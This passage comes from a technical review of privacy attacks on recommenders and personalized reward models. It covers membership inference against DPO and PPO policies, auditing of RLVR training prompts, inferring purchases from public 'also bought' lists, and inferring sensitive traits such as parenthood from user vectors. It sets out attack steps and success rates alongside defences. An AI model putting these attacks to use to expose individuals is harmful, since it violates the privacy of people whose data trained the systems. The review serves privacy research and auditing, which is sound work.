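| DropoutNet, 1M | 93.4% | 99.8% | 50.0% | 24.6% |
| DropoutNet, 100K | 91.0% | 68.9% | 50.8% | 21.3% |
| Heater, 1M | 83.8% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
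| Heater, 100K | 75.2% | 56.1% | 49.2% | 3.2% |

The shadow attack exposed some people even though its accuracy was close to random guessing, which is how Chi and colleagues describe it. In three of the four cases, it could identify more than a fifth of the members while wrongly flagging only 1% of non-members. Even at its best, the new attack would wrongly flag many non-members when members are rare. With 1,000 members among 100,000 people, it would flag 998 members and 990 non-members.

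The researchers also tried adding noise to members' histories under differential privacy, where a smaller privacy budget ε means stronger protection. For DropoutNet on the smaller dataset, the attack's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 80.0% at ε = 1 and to 51.0% at ε = 0.1. They didn't measure how much the noise worsened the recommendations.

He, Chen and colleagues point out that two people with similar tastes may get similar recommendations even if only one of them was in the training data. For every attack that compares lists, a close match between someone's list and their history is therefore weak evidence of membership. A stricter experiment would pair each member with a non-member with similar tastes.

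### Purchases that show up in public lists

Some attacks recover individual purchases without seeing the target's own recommendations. Many shops list, under each product, other things its buyers bought. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that changes in these public lists can reveal one customer's purchases. The attacker knows some of the target's items, perhaps from reviews, and keeps checking the lists under those items. When the target buys something new, the system counts the new item as slightly more similar to everything else they own, so it may enter or climb several of those lists at once.

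On Amazon, the researchers followed a reviewer who had written about many gay-themed books and films. Another film with that theme appeared in the lists for five items he had reviewed, and its sales rank rose from just under 50,000 to under 20,000. Using their algorithm, the researchers inferred that he had bought the film, and within a month he reviewed it. They could not see purchase records, so they could confirm only purchases that the buyer later made public.

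The researchers measured the attack's accuracy on LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books. They followed three very active users for four months and treated 200 of each user's books as known. The attack made 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy, or 6 per user with 90% accuracy at a stricter threshold. They also simulated a shop with 10,000 users from a Netflix dataset and made half of each user's ratings public. Among users with at least 100 public ratings, the attack recovered 4.5% of one month's transactions at 90% accuracy.

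An attacker could also guess purchases from a person's tastes, so Calandrino and colleagues tested whether their attack did better than that. Hunch, a recommendation site, asked users multiple-choice questions about themselves and published statistics on which answers went together. The attack used changes in those statistics to infer simulated users' hidden answers, and got about 74% right. A predictor given the same known answers and statistics, but not the changes, got 34%. This comparison makes the result more convincing than most in this field.

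The attack works less well when the lists are updated with many people's actions at once. The music service Last.fm updated its lists only once during six months of observation, and for one user the attack's most cautious setting gave 7 correct inferences at 70% accuracy. Small services and obscure items leak more because one person's action changes the numbers more. A site for people with a rare illness would probably be small and full of obscure items.

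### Rebuilding clicks from what the system showed

A company may guard its record of what users clicked but share its record of what it showed them more freely, for example between departments. *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure* (Xin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an attacker can work out users' clicks from what the system showed them. The attacker sees ten items shown to a user, without knowing which ones the user clicked, and tries to name five items the user had clicked earlier. To do this, the attacker trains a neural network on 80% of users, for whom the attacker has both records, and the researchers test it on other users.

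With 50 guesses at the five clicks, the best version of the attack recovered 23.6% of them on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site with 64,573 answers in the dataset. On MIND, a news dataset with 34,376 articles, it recovered 87.7%. Some of that 87.7% probably comes from popularity, because news readers tend to click the same few stories, but the experiments didn't compare the attack with guessing the most popular ones.

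The proposed defence swaps some of the displayed items for random ones. On Zhihu, replacing 20% of them cut the attack's success by about 40% and kept about 80% of the recommendation accuracy, since a fifth of the useful recommendations were lost. Swapping only the items that fit the user least well preserved more accuracy. Swapping the best-fitting ones protected privacy better but made the recommendations worse, which suggests that the most useful items are also the most revealing. The test may overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker's network had learned from unaltered lists. An attacker who knew about the random items could train on altered lists.

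### How much the attacker needs

Shadow attacks depend on how well the shadow recommender imitates the target. When Zhang and colleagues used a neural shadow recommender against a simpler target on the Amazon music data, the attack's AUC dropped from 0.926 to 0.513, even though the data came from the same source. In Chi and colleagues' 2024 tests on MovieLens, when the shadow recommender's data and algorithm both differed from the target's, the attack flagged almost everyone as a member in most settings. Attacks that compare a target's list with a reference list avoid this problem.

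Attackers still need to see a person's recommendations, but for some attacks a short list is enough. In a test on MovieLens, the 2024 attack by Chi and colleagues stayed above 97.5% accuracy with anything from 10 to 100 visible recommendations, and the accuracy of the 2026 attack also changed little over that range. The 2021 shadow attack depends more on length. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, cutting the visible recommendations from 100 to 20 lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.764. The 2026 attack also needs a service that lets the attacker submit a person's history and then request recommendations again without it. Ordinary shops don't let strangers do this, but a partner company with direct access to the recommender might be able to.

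All these membership attacks rely on the strong assumption that the attacker already knows the target's past items. Someone who already has a clinic's patient records learns little from confirming that the clinic trained on them. The attacks are more worrying if the history comes from another source, such as a public profile. The attack on public lists requires less access than the others, since anyone can read the lists and people often reveal part of their history in reviews.

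### Which conditions recur when a reward model ranks answers

P-RLHF most resembles the systems in the 2021 experiments because it gives every new user the same embedding. An attacker who knows some of the target's past choices could check whether the ranking of answers follows those choices or matches the ranking for an account with no history.

VPL, PLUS and LoRe are more like the hybrid recommenders, since they can personalize for people whose comparisons were not in the training data. A personalized ranking from these models therefore does not indicate membership, and the attacker would have to test whether the model fits the target's comparisons better than it fits those of similar people. The attacker can also adapt the reference query by submitting the same prompt and answers without the comparisons.

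Shadow data may be easier to get than for a commercial shop, because PRISM is open to researchers and the methods are published, though a company's own users may differ from PRISM's participants. Ranked lists are harder to get, because a chatbot user normally sees one answer, or two to choose between, rather than a list of ten or more. An attacker who can query the reward model directly can learn much more, because they get exact scores for any answers they submit.

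Chatbots don't publish lists of related answers, so the 2011 attack has no direct equivalent. But if a company often retrains a shared reward model and lets outsiders query it, outsiders could still compare scores before and after each update. With few contributors, one person's labels could visibly change those scores.

Some systems also put a person's past choices in the prompt, so an attacker may be able to tell whose data is there even if it was never used for training. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed two attacks that test whether a recommender's system prompt contains a particular person's history, and found the threat realistic on recent open models. A reward model that reads retrieved comparisons or a PLUS summary has a similar prompt, and protecting its training data would not hide whose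 record is in that prompt.

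## Do reward models and aligned chatbots reveal whose preferences trained them?

An attacker who can query a reward model can run a simple membership test using only its scores for the two answers in a preference pair. The test works because models usually do better on their training data than on new data.

### The train-test gap as a signal

Suppose the attacker holds a preference pair and knows which answer the person preferred. The attacker asks the reward model to score both answers and guesses "member" whenever the preferred answer scores higher. This rule catches a share of members equal to the model's training accuracy. It correctly clears the non-members that the model gets wrong, a share equal to one minus its test accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

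balanced accuracy = ½ · [training accuracy + (1 − test accuracy)] = 0.5 + gap / 2

If a model is right on 90% of training pairs and 65% of new ones, the gap is 25 points and the attack's balanced accuracy is 62.5%. With a gap as wide as LoRe's, balanced accuracy would be about 69%.

When members are rare, the rule flags too many non-members to expose a single pair. If 1,000 of 100,000 pairs are members, it flags 900 of them correctly and 64,350 other pairs wrongly. The attacker can do better by using the size of the gap between the scores, or by pooling several pairs from one person. Suppose the attacker has 20 pairs from each person and flags a person if the model gets at least 17 of them right. If the model's errors were independent, this would catch 87% of members and wrongly flag only 4% of non-members. In practice the errors cluster, because people with ordinary tastes are easy to predict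 whether or not the model trained on them. More non-members would therefore be flagged, but detecting a person by pooling is still much easier than detecting a single pair.

Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, measured how attacks improve as the gap grows between a model's fit to its training text and its fit to new text. They studied ordinary language models, not reward models, and fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and is unrelated to LoRe. Over ten passes through the data, the AUC of the best attack rose as the gap widened, in some cases to nearly 1.

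Training for three passes gave more realistic models, which still did relatively well on new text. For Llama-2 trained on medical exam questions, the best attack then had an AUC of 0.775, or 0.689 without the original model for comparison. The comparison helps because some texts are easy for any language model, and an attacker who sees only the fine-tuned model may mistake them for training data. Ran and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. A very high dropout rate lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154, with little loss of quality.

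### Comparing the policy before and after training

Most outsiders can access only the policy, the language model that writes the answers. How much the policy reveals about the preference pairs may depend on how developers trained it. In the older method, developers first fit a reward model to the pairs. The policy then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

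Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It inverts the formula for the ideal policy, which gives the reward in terms of the policy π and the reference policy π₀:

r(x, a) = (1/η) · log[π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] + c(x)

The constant c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a person's choice in terms of the policy alone:

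P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | x) = σ((1/η) · {log[π(a₁ | x) / π₀(a₁ | x)] − log[π(a₂ | x) / π₀(a₂ | x)]})

DPO adjusts the policy until this formula fits the labels, so the policy acts as its own implicit reward model. DPO also changes the probabilities of the exact answers in the preference pairs, whereas PPO trains on answers that the policy generates.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built an attack on this difference, called PREMIA. For each answer it computes the ratio

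ρ(a) = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

A high ratio for a preferred answer, or a low one for a rejected answer, suggests that the answer was in the training data. To test a whole preference pair, PREMIA subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred answer's. If training tripled the probability of the preferred answer and halved the probability of the rejected one, the pair scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A pair outside the training data might score 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

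The attacker needs the text of the pair and access to token probabilities from both the target and reference models, which is realistic mainly for models with public weights. The reference model need not be an exact match. Feng and colleagues still achieved an AUC of 0.86 for whole pairs on Stack Exchange data when they attacked Open-LLaMA 3B with the 7B version as the reference, and 0.88 when they swapped the two.

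They tested nine models on two datasets. The Stack Exchange pairs consist of answers to users' questions, with the answer that got more votes counted as preferred. The IMDB pairs are film-review texts in which the more positive one counts as preferred. The table gives AUCs for some of the models:

| Model | Stack Exchange, preferred answer alone, DPO | Stack Exchange, whole pair, DPO | Stack Exchange, whole pair, PPO | IMDB, whole pair, DPO | IMDB, whole pair, PPO |
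|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.824 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.858 | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| Open-LLaMA 3B | 0.789 | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | 0.774 | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.803 | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

On Stack Exchange, the attack recognised whole pairs more easily than single answers, and DPO exposed the pairs far more than PPO did. On IMDB, the attack barely worked against the larger models, even under DPO. Telling a positive review from a negative one is easy, and Mistral 7B did so with over 90% accuracy after training on a fifth of the data. A model that has learned the general rule can do the task with little memorisation of particular pairs, so its train-test gap stays small.

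Neither dataset links a preference to a person. Votes on Stack Exchange come from many people, and the IMDB labels follow the tone of the text. The attack therefore shows only that a preference pair was in the training data. An attacker would need another source to learn whose choice the pair records. Feng and colleagues also report only AUCs, so it is unclear how many pairs an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

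### How far the case against DPO holds

Feng and colleagues also argue from theory that DPO leaks more. They bound how far each method's policy can fall short of the best achievable reward. Three errors enter the bounds: the error in the learned reward (ε_r), the error from seeing a limited set of prompts (ε_x), and the error from seeing a limited set of answers (ε_y). According to their proofs, the shortfall is at most:

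| | On the training data | On new data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2ε_r | 2ε_r + 2ε_x + 2ε_y |
| PPO | 2ε_r + 2ε_y | 2ε_r + 2ε_x |

DPO's guarantee is better on the training data but worse on new data. They interpret this as a tendency to overfit, and another theorem links overfitting to membership inference.

The argument has two weaknesses. The table compares upper limits on the shortfall, and a method with a higher limit may still have the smaller shortfall. The derivation also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, although DPO's implicit reward depends on it. If the weight of that penalty, 1/η, is zero, the formula above gives every answer to a prompt the same reward. In the experiments, the weight was 0.4 for DPO and started at 0.1 for PPO.

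The theorem about overfitting never guarantees that an attack does better than a coin toss. It gives a lower bound on a membership score for which zero means even odds. That bound cannot exceed zero, because it subtracts a nonnegative loss from the logarithm of a probability, which is at most zero.

In the experiments, the difference between DPO and PPO on Stack Exchange is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the settings. DPO's learning rate was about nine times as high as PPO's, and stronger updates generally leave stronger traces of the training data. A fairer comparison would train both methods until they reached the same quality. For Mistral 7B on Stack Exchange, the PPO policy earned a higher average reward than the DPO policy (−0.77 against −1.04), so PPO's greater privacy did not come from failing to learn the task. But this measure would favour PPO if the reward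 model that scored the policies had also guided PPO's training.

PREMIA also attacks only the finished policy. Under PPO, the reward model fits the preference pairs directly, and Feng and colleagues did not test it. A company may get some protection from PPO if it keeps its reward model private, but publishing the model or selling access to its scores exposes it to the train-test gap attack, however little the policy reveals.

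### Which preferences a reward model memorizes

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* examines reward models directly. It measures counterfactual memorization, which compares models that trained on a preference pair with otherwise similar models that did not:

memorization = average probability of the person's choice when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not

If models that trained on a pair give the person's choice a probability of 0.95 and models that didn't give it 0.40, memorization is 0.55. If the models that didn't train on the pair give it 0.93, memorization is only 0.02, because the choice was easy to predict without training on the pair. Averaged over all pairs, the measure is a version of the train-test gap that uses probabilities instead of counting right and wrong predictions. The per-pair values also show which pairs account for the gap.

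The researchers drew 25 subsets from each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, and trained a reward model on each subset. Each subset contained either all of a person's preference pairs or none, and each person was in 20 subsets and out of 5. The PRISM data contained about 57,900 pairs. The Community Alignment data contained about 137,000 pairs from roughly 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States.

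The researchers trained the models from the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, making three passes through the data. Accuracy on new pairs peaked after one pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, then fell to 63% and 69%. The researchers trained past the peak to study memorization, so a developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less of it. A smaller experiment with a three-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, with slightly more memorization.

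Most pairs were easy to predict with or without training on them, and strongly memorized pairs were rare. The models had learned that people prefer long answers that do what the prompt asks, and they applied this rule to new pairs. The strongly memorized pairs tended to be exceptions to it. The models could fit the choice of a short answer, a refusal or an answer in a language other than English only by memorizing it. They also memorized a choice more when the chosen answer came from a generally unpopular chatbot.

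The researchers did not run a membership attack, but these results suggest that one would most expose people who often disagree with the majority. The model would have predicted the choices of people with common tastes anyway, so those choices leave little trace in it. An average over all users would hide this difference.

### Education or recruitment?

To find out what drives memorization, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorization from features of the answers and the user, then calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. In PRISM, all the user traits together contributed about a seventh as much as which chatbots wrote the answers.

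In Community Alignment, user traits mattered more, mainly because of the lowest education group, people who had completed secondary school at most. Reward models that had not trained on this group's choices predicted them much less accurately than other groups' choices. Training on them closed part of that gap, which is why the group's memorization was high. The models never received anyone's education level, so the difference must have come from something in the prompts or the choices.

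The statistical pattern may not come from education. Participants in Community Alignment were recruited in two waves, the second intended to add people with less education. Roughly nine in ten people in the lowest education group came from the second wave, and almost everyone in that wave belonged to the group. Anything else that set the second wave apart, such as its timing, its instructions or how carefully people compared the answers, would produce the same pattern. The researchers looked for differences in English proficiency and in the topics people discussed, and found none. They describe the finding in one place as memorization of a user trait and in another as an artefact of how the dataset was built.

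Separating the two explanations would require comparing people with little education in the first wave with everyone else in that wave, but only about 2% of the users, around 15 people, are in that first group. The distinction would hardly matter to an attacker within this dataset, because recognising that someone belonged to the second wave would reveal their education almost with certainty. It matters a great deal for other datasets. If education itself caused the effect, less educated people would be easier to identify in any preference data in which they are a minority, whereas if recruitment caused it, the risk would fall on whichever group a company recruited separately.

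The estimates are also noisy because only five models were trained without each pair. Each subset leaves out a fifth of all users, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of removing one person.

### When a checker replaces human preferences

Many developers also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The training uses no preference labels or human-written answers to imitate, so the prompts are the training data that an attacker might detect.

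Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared training with verifiable rewards to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions. They trained the language model Qwen2-7B on half of a set of 128 mathematics problems (the members) and held out the other half (the non-members). After two passes of supervised fine-tuning, an attack based on the probability the model assigned to the written solution had an AUC of 0.908. After a matching amount of training with verifiable rewards, the AUC was 0.494, about the same as before training. This training made the written solutions less probable, but by the same amount for members and non-members, so the change did not help the attack distinguish between them.

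The model's success rate gave a different result. Before training, the model succeeded in 14.1% of its attempts at the member problems and 13.2% of those at the others. After training, the figures were 17.0% and 8.8%. By the formula for the train-test gap, guessing "member" whenever one attempt succeeds would have a balanced accuracy of about 54%. That signal is weak and, with 64 problems in each group, uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points.

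A better attack looks for changes in behaviour. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, developed one called Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA), which they intend for data owners who suspect that someone has trained on their problems without permission. It works as follows:

1. The auditor has the trained model and its earlier version each write several answers to a prompt.
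2. A checker counts how many of each model's answers are correct.
3. The auditor measures how far the two models' token probabilities differ on the trained model's answers.
4. A classifier, trained on prompts whose membership is known, combines these measurements into one score.

On two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two training algorithms, DIBA had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.84. Older attacks that score a piece of text, including versions that used the model's own answers, had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.65 on the same models. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, DIBA found 7% to 15% of members, and the older attacks found less than 2%. These percentages are rough because the test had only 508 prompts, so a rate of 0.1% allows no false positives.

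DIBA most easily detected prompts on which training changed the model's success rate, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.94. It did little or no better than chance on prompts that the model could already solve every time. DIBA started near chance and improved during training as the model's success on training prompts increasingly exceeded its success on new ones. Its false alarms were mostly easy problems that the model had learned to solve more reliably by training on other problems.

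These results cast doubt on PREMIA's reassuring figures for PPO. Like training with verifiable rewards, PPO reinforces answers that the policy writes itself, so evidence of training may appear in how the policy responds to a prompt and not in the probabilities of the two stored answers, which are all that PREMIA measures. An attacker with access to the reward model could try using its scores in place of DIBA's checker. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and they caution that their method does not extend directly to subjective preferences, so it is still unknown how easily an attacker could identify a PPO policy's training prompts.

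### Adding the user to the model

None of these studies tests a reward model that receives the user's identity or profile. Feng and colleagues used preference pairs that were not linked to individual users. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* used data that identified who made each choice but did not give the models that information. Dai and colleagues trained on problems with no human preferences, as did Liu and colleagues.

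Conditioning on the user would give an attacker a new comparison. In P-RLHF, for example, someone with access to the model could score a preference pair with the target's embedding and again with the generic embedding that new users get. If the model predicts the target's choice only with the target's own embedding, it may have trained on that pair, or the embedding may have captured a taste that carries over to pairs the model has never seen. To tell these apart, researchers would need to hold back some of each person's choices from training and compare the results on those with the results on the rest. Splitting the data by user, as in the memorization study, would not work because the model has no fitted embedding for the people left out.

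Membership would also have two meanings, since a person's comparisons could be used to train the shared parts of the model or only to produce that person's user vector. A new user's comparisons in LoRe or VPL affect only the vector. An attack on the shared parts would correctly indicate that the person was not in the training data, but an attack on the vector might still recover which comparisons were used to produce it.

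Conditioning could make membership easier or harder to detect. A separate vector of numbers for each user gives the model more room to memorize individual choices, which should widen the train-test gap. But the shared model in the memorization study memorized unusual choices because it had no other way to fit them. If a user's vector could encode a preference for short answers, the shared model would need to memorize less about that user's individual choices, though the vector would then hold the information.

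## Can a record of someone's preferences reveal traits they never stated?

Companies often share user vectors with outside service providers, as Beková and Alves note. A provider with only the vectors could try the attack that recovers gender from film recommenders' user vectors. Nobody appears to have published this attack on a user-conditioned reward model. Indirect evidence suggests that current preference vectors contain little information about people's lasting tastes, but even a very small difference in taste between two groups can be enough to reveal which group someone belongs to.

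### What one weight can reveal

Suppose 10% of users have a sensitive trait. Among everyone else, one weight in the user vector follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Among people with the trait, the curve has the same shape but its mean is 1. An attacker who sees a weight w can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of the trait by a likelihood ratio. The ratio measures how much more common that weight is among people with the trait than among the rest, and here it equals

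likelihood ratio = exp((w − 0.5) / v)

where v is the variance. For a weight of 2 and a variance of 1, the ratio is exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The odds start at 1 to 9, which is 0.11, and rise to 0.50, so the probability of the trait goes from 10% to about 33%. The attacker's suspicion has more than tripled, but two out of three people with this weight still don't have the trait.

In practice, the system estimates the weight from a limited number of comparisons. If estimation adds noise with a variance of 3, the total variance is 4 and the likelihood ratio for the same weight falls to exp(0.375), or about 1.45. The probability then rises only from 10% to about 14%. An attacker who treats the noisy weight as exact would still estimate the probability at 33%.

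Noise variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. If 15 comparisons leave a noise variance of 3, then 45 leave about 1, and a weight of 2 implies a probability of 19%. Additional weights also help offset the noise. Four independent weights of 2, each as noisy as in the second case, bring the probability back to 33%. Across all users, an attack using one weight would have an AUC of 0.76 without the noise and 0.64 with it.

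The example assumes that the trait shifts the weight by a full standard deviation. The size of the shift for real traits and reward models has to be measured, but the best evidence so far is about whether the weights contain any personal information at all.

### Testing the personal part of the weights

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method of Eldagla and colleagues, starts from the LoRe formula and splits each user's weights in two:

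r_u(x, a) = e(x, a) · V · (w̄ + δ_u)

All users share the term w̄, and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. Unlike LoRe's weights, these terms can be negative, so one user can reward what another penalises. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves an ordinary reward model for the whole population. The difference in accuracy between the full model and this reduced one measures how much the personal terms contribute.

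On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 preference pairs each, the contribution to accuracy on new pairs was −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. On PRISM, which has roughly a tenth as much data per user, a user's own direction did no better than another user's.

They checked several mundane explanations for the Community Alignment result. The method penalises large personal terms, which might have suppressed a real signal, but removing the penalty did not help (−0.0012 ± 0.0024). Fitting personal terms for 60 new users while keeping everything else fixed did not help either. With five pairs per new user, accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 66.6% for the population's direction alone, because the personal terms had fitted noise. With 50 pairs, it was 66.1%.

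A null result is informative only if the method could have detected an effect, so Eldagla and colleagues built 60 artificial users with known likes and dislikes along ten stylistic dimensions. All of them judged answers from the same pool. For these users, a user's own direction outperformed another user's by 40 percentage points on new pairs.

One experiment planted a preference in the real PRISM data by dividing users into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction, such as how confident an answer sounds, and altering the numbers that represent the answers to match. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, while a single direction for everybody reached only 57%.

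This last test resembles a trait attack, since the planted groups are a hidden attribute with two values. RBD matched about 99% of users to the right group, but only 47% to 56% without the planted signal, which is close to chance. However, the groups differed strongly. The planted shift was half as large as the typical difference between two answers, and the researchers report no results for a weaker shift.

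Eldagla and colleagues used two datasets and one underlying reward model, and they say they could have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded in another way. Even among the artificial users, RBD assigned roughly half to another user's direction.

Other experiments suggest the same. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model used P-RLHF embeddings fitted to each participant's original ratings, and another was trained on everyone's ratings pooled together. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but the personal embeddings did only marginally better than pooled training. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict how individual annotators judge texts, and found no relevant association between the annotators' backgrounds and their judgements.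 This matters for privacy because statistical association is symmetric, so a trait that doesn't help predict someone's judgements can't be inferred from them either.

### How slight a preference could still expose a trait

An association between a trait and a person's choices may be too weak to improve predictions but still let an attacker infer the trait by combining evidence from many choices. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. Members of one group choose the warmer of two answers slightly more than half the time, and members of the other slightly less than half the time. An attacker can guess a person's group by checking whether they chose the warmer answer in most cases.

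| Share of warm choices in the two groups | Choices observed | Group guessed correctly | Gain in predicting the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 15 | 53% | 0.1 points |
| 51% and 49% | 225 | 62% | 0.2 points |
| 55% and 45% | 15 | 65% | 1.5 points |
| 55% and 45% | 225 | 93% | 4.3 points |

These figures are calculations, not experimental results. The last column shows how much a personalized model could improve on a coin toss by guessing the user's group and predicting the choice that group favors. If the guess is right with probability q and each group leans d points away from 50%, the gain is (2q − 1) · d.

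The second row shows why RBD offers only limited reassurance. A gain of 0.2 points is about as large as the ±0.19 points of variation that Eldagla and colleagues measured, so their experiment could not have distinguished it from zero, yet the attacker's accuracy would have risen from 50% to 62%. They probably would have noticed the leak in the last row, because a gain of 4.3 points is far outside that range.

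The calculation favours the attacker because it assumes that every comparison offers a warmer answer, that the choices are independent, and that the attacker knows warmth is what matters. A user vector also compresses the choices and may discard small differences in them. For example, RBD's fitted user directions were nearly identical to the population's. But an attacker can subtract the shared part and magnify the rest, so even a small difference from the population may still be informative.

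### Weights that record comparisons

A user vector can also hold information about the comparisons a person made, even when it captures nothing about their taste. The clearest case is LoRe. Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred answer by its punctuation. When they formatted both answers the same way and reran the code, accuracy on new pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%.

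Their main comparison on Community Alignment used the corrected data. LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of new ones, while the reward model it started from reached 64% on new pairs. With only one direction in its basis, LoRe could memorize little and came within half a point of that model. Its accuracy dropped as the basis grew.

LoRe's train-test gap would give a simple membership attack a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, but this figure is also a calculation, and nobody has run the attack. RBD scored 72.5% on training pairs and 67% on new ones, so the same calculation gives about 0.53. RBD memorized less and was also more accurate on new pairs, so in this case better privacy would not reduce accuracy. Because the training and test pairs came from the same people, the gap reflects memorization of particular comparisons and not just what the model learned about each person's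 taste.

Memorized comparisons can expose traits because chatbot users choose their own topics. Someone who suspects that a person asked about a particular illness, and can guess the text of the comparison closely enough, could test whether that comparison was used to produce the person's vector. A trait classifier might not need the text. If weights fitted to questions about pregnancy differ systematically from weights fitted to questions about football, the classifier can learn the difference regardless of which responses the person preferred. Whether LoRe's weights differ in this way is unknown.

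Variational preference learning (VPL) can also fail in the opposite way, by storing nothing about the user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) calls this posterior collapse. When the encoder summarises the comparisons poorly, and the prompt and answer alone already predict most choices, VPL's penalty pushes training to give every user the same starting distribution, which the reward model then ignores. The result works like an ordinary reward model, and its user vectors reveal nothing about the user.

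Kim and Kim checked for collapse by counting active units, the entries of the vector whose average value varies noticeably from user to user. Their simulated users wanted different qualities in an answer, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter model at one setting of the penalty. SPL (swap-guided preference learning) is their method.

| Simulated users | Method | Correct on new choices | Active units |
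|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | Ordinary reward model | 62.6% | none to count |
| Two types | VPL | 62.7% | 91% |
| Two types | SPL | 63.7% | 97% |
| Four types | Ordinary reward model | 57.4% | none to count |
| Four types | VPL | 57.1% | 0% |
| Four types | SPL | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types of user, VPL collapsed at every penalty setting tested, for both model sizes. With two types, whether it collapsed depended on the settings. In the run shown, 91% of the vector was active and the vectors clearly differed between users, but VPL predicted choices no better than the ordinary model. Such a vector may still reveal something about the comparisons behind it, so a company can't assume it is harmless just because it doesn't help predict preferences.

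SPL prevents collapse by making a second copy of each user's comparisons with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. It trains the encoder to give this copy the mirror image of the user's original vector, which an encoder that ignores the choices cannot do. This improves personalization, and it is designed to make the vector depend more on what the person chose. Current systems may therefore be private partly because they personalize poorly, and they would lose that part of their privacy as they improve.

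### Searching user vectors in plain language

The usual trait attack needs a list of people who have disclosed the trait. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, show how to do without one. The researchers, who work at Amazon, treat each user vector as a mixture of a few behaviours, such as gardening or buying premium dog food:

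user vector ≈ w₁ · d₁ + w₂ · d₂ + …

Each dₖ is the direction of one behaviour and each wₖ is its strength in this user, which is zero for most behaviours. The method works as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few active features, finds the directions.
2. A language model reads the histories of ten users in whom a feature is strong and ten in whom it is absent, and gives the feature a name and a description.
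3. Someone types a query such as "new parents". A language model rates how relevant each named feature is to it.
4. The system ranks all users by the strength of the relevant features.

The researchers tested this on the Amazon purchases of about 5,000 American consumers who had answered a survey about life events. Each vector held 128 numbers computed from the categories of things people had bought. The autoencoder split the vectors into 512 features, about 23 of which were active in a typical vector.

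Two queries were about becoming a parent in 2021, which 5.2% of the people reported, and moving home that year, which 21.5% reported. For each query, the researchers took as many people from the top of the ranking as had reported the event. On average over the two queries, people who had reported the event were 5.3 times as common in this top group as in the whole population. This ratio cannot exceed 4.7 for moving, because at that point everyone selected would have moved. The ratio for new parents must therefore be about 6 or more, so at least 30% of the 226 people ranked highest were new parents.

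Demographic traits were harder to find. On MovieLens 1M, the researchers searched for 14 groups defined by age, gender and occupation, and the average AUC was 0.58 for one recommender and 0.60 for another. Classifiers trained on disclosed traits do much better with full rating histories, but this attacker needs no disclosures. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that their method makes it easier for anyone who holds the vectors and the example users' histories to infer sensitive traits.

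Traits are easier to infer from shopping vectors because purchases are revealing in themselves. New parents buy nappies, for example, while a choice between two answers gives less direct evidence. The method also suits some reward models better than others. LoRe has only a handful of weights per user, which leaves little to separate into features. In *PRISM-X*, each P-RLHF embedding consisted of ten vectors as wide as the language model's own word vectors. Embeddings of that size could plausibly yield named features in a system with many thousands of users.

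Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, offer another way to read a vector without trait labels. They add an invented word for each author to a language model's vocabulary and train the model on the author's posts, so that the word's vector comes to reflect how the author writes. They then compare it with the vectors of two lists of words, A and B:

score = (average similarity to A − average similarity to B) / spread of all the similarities

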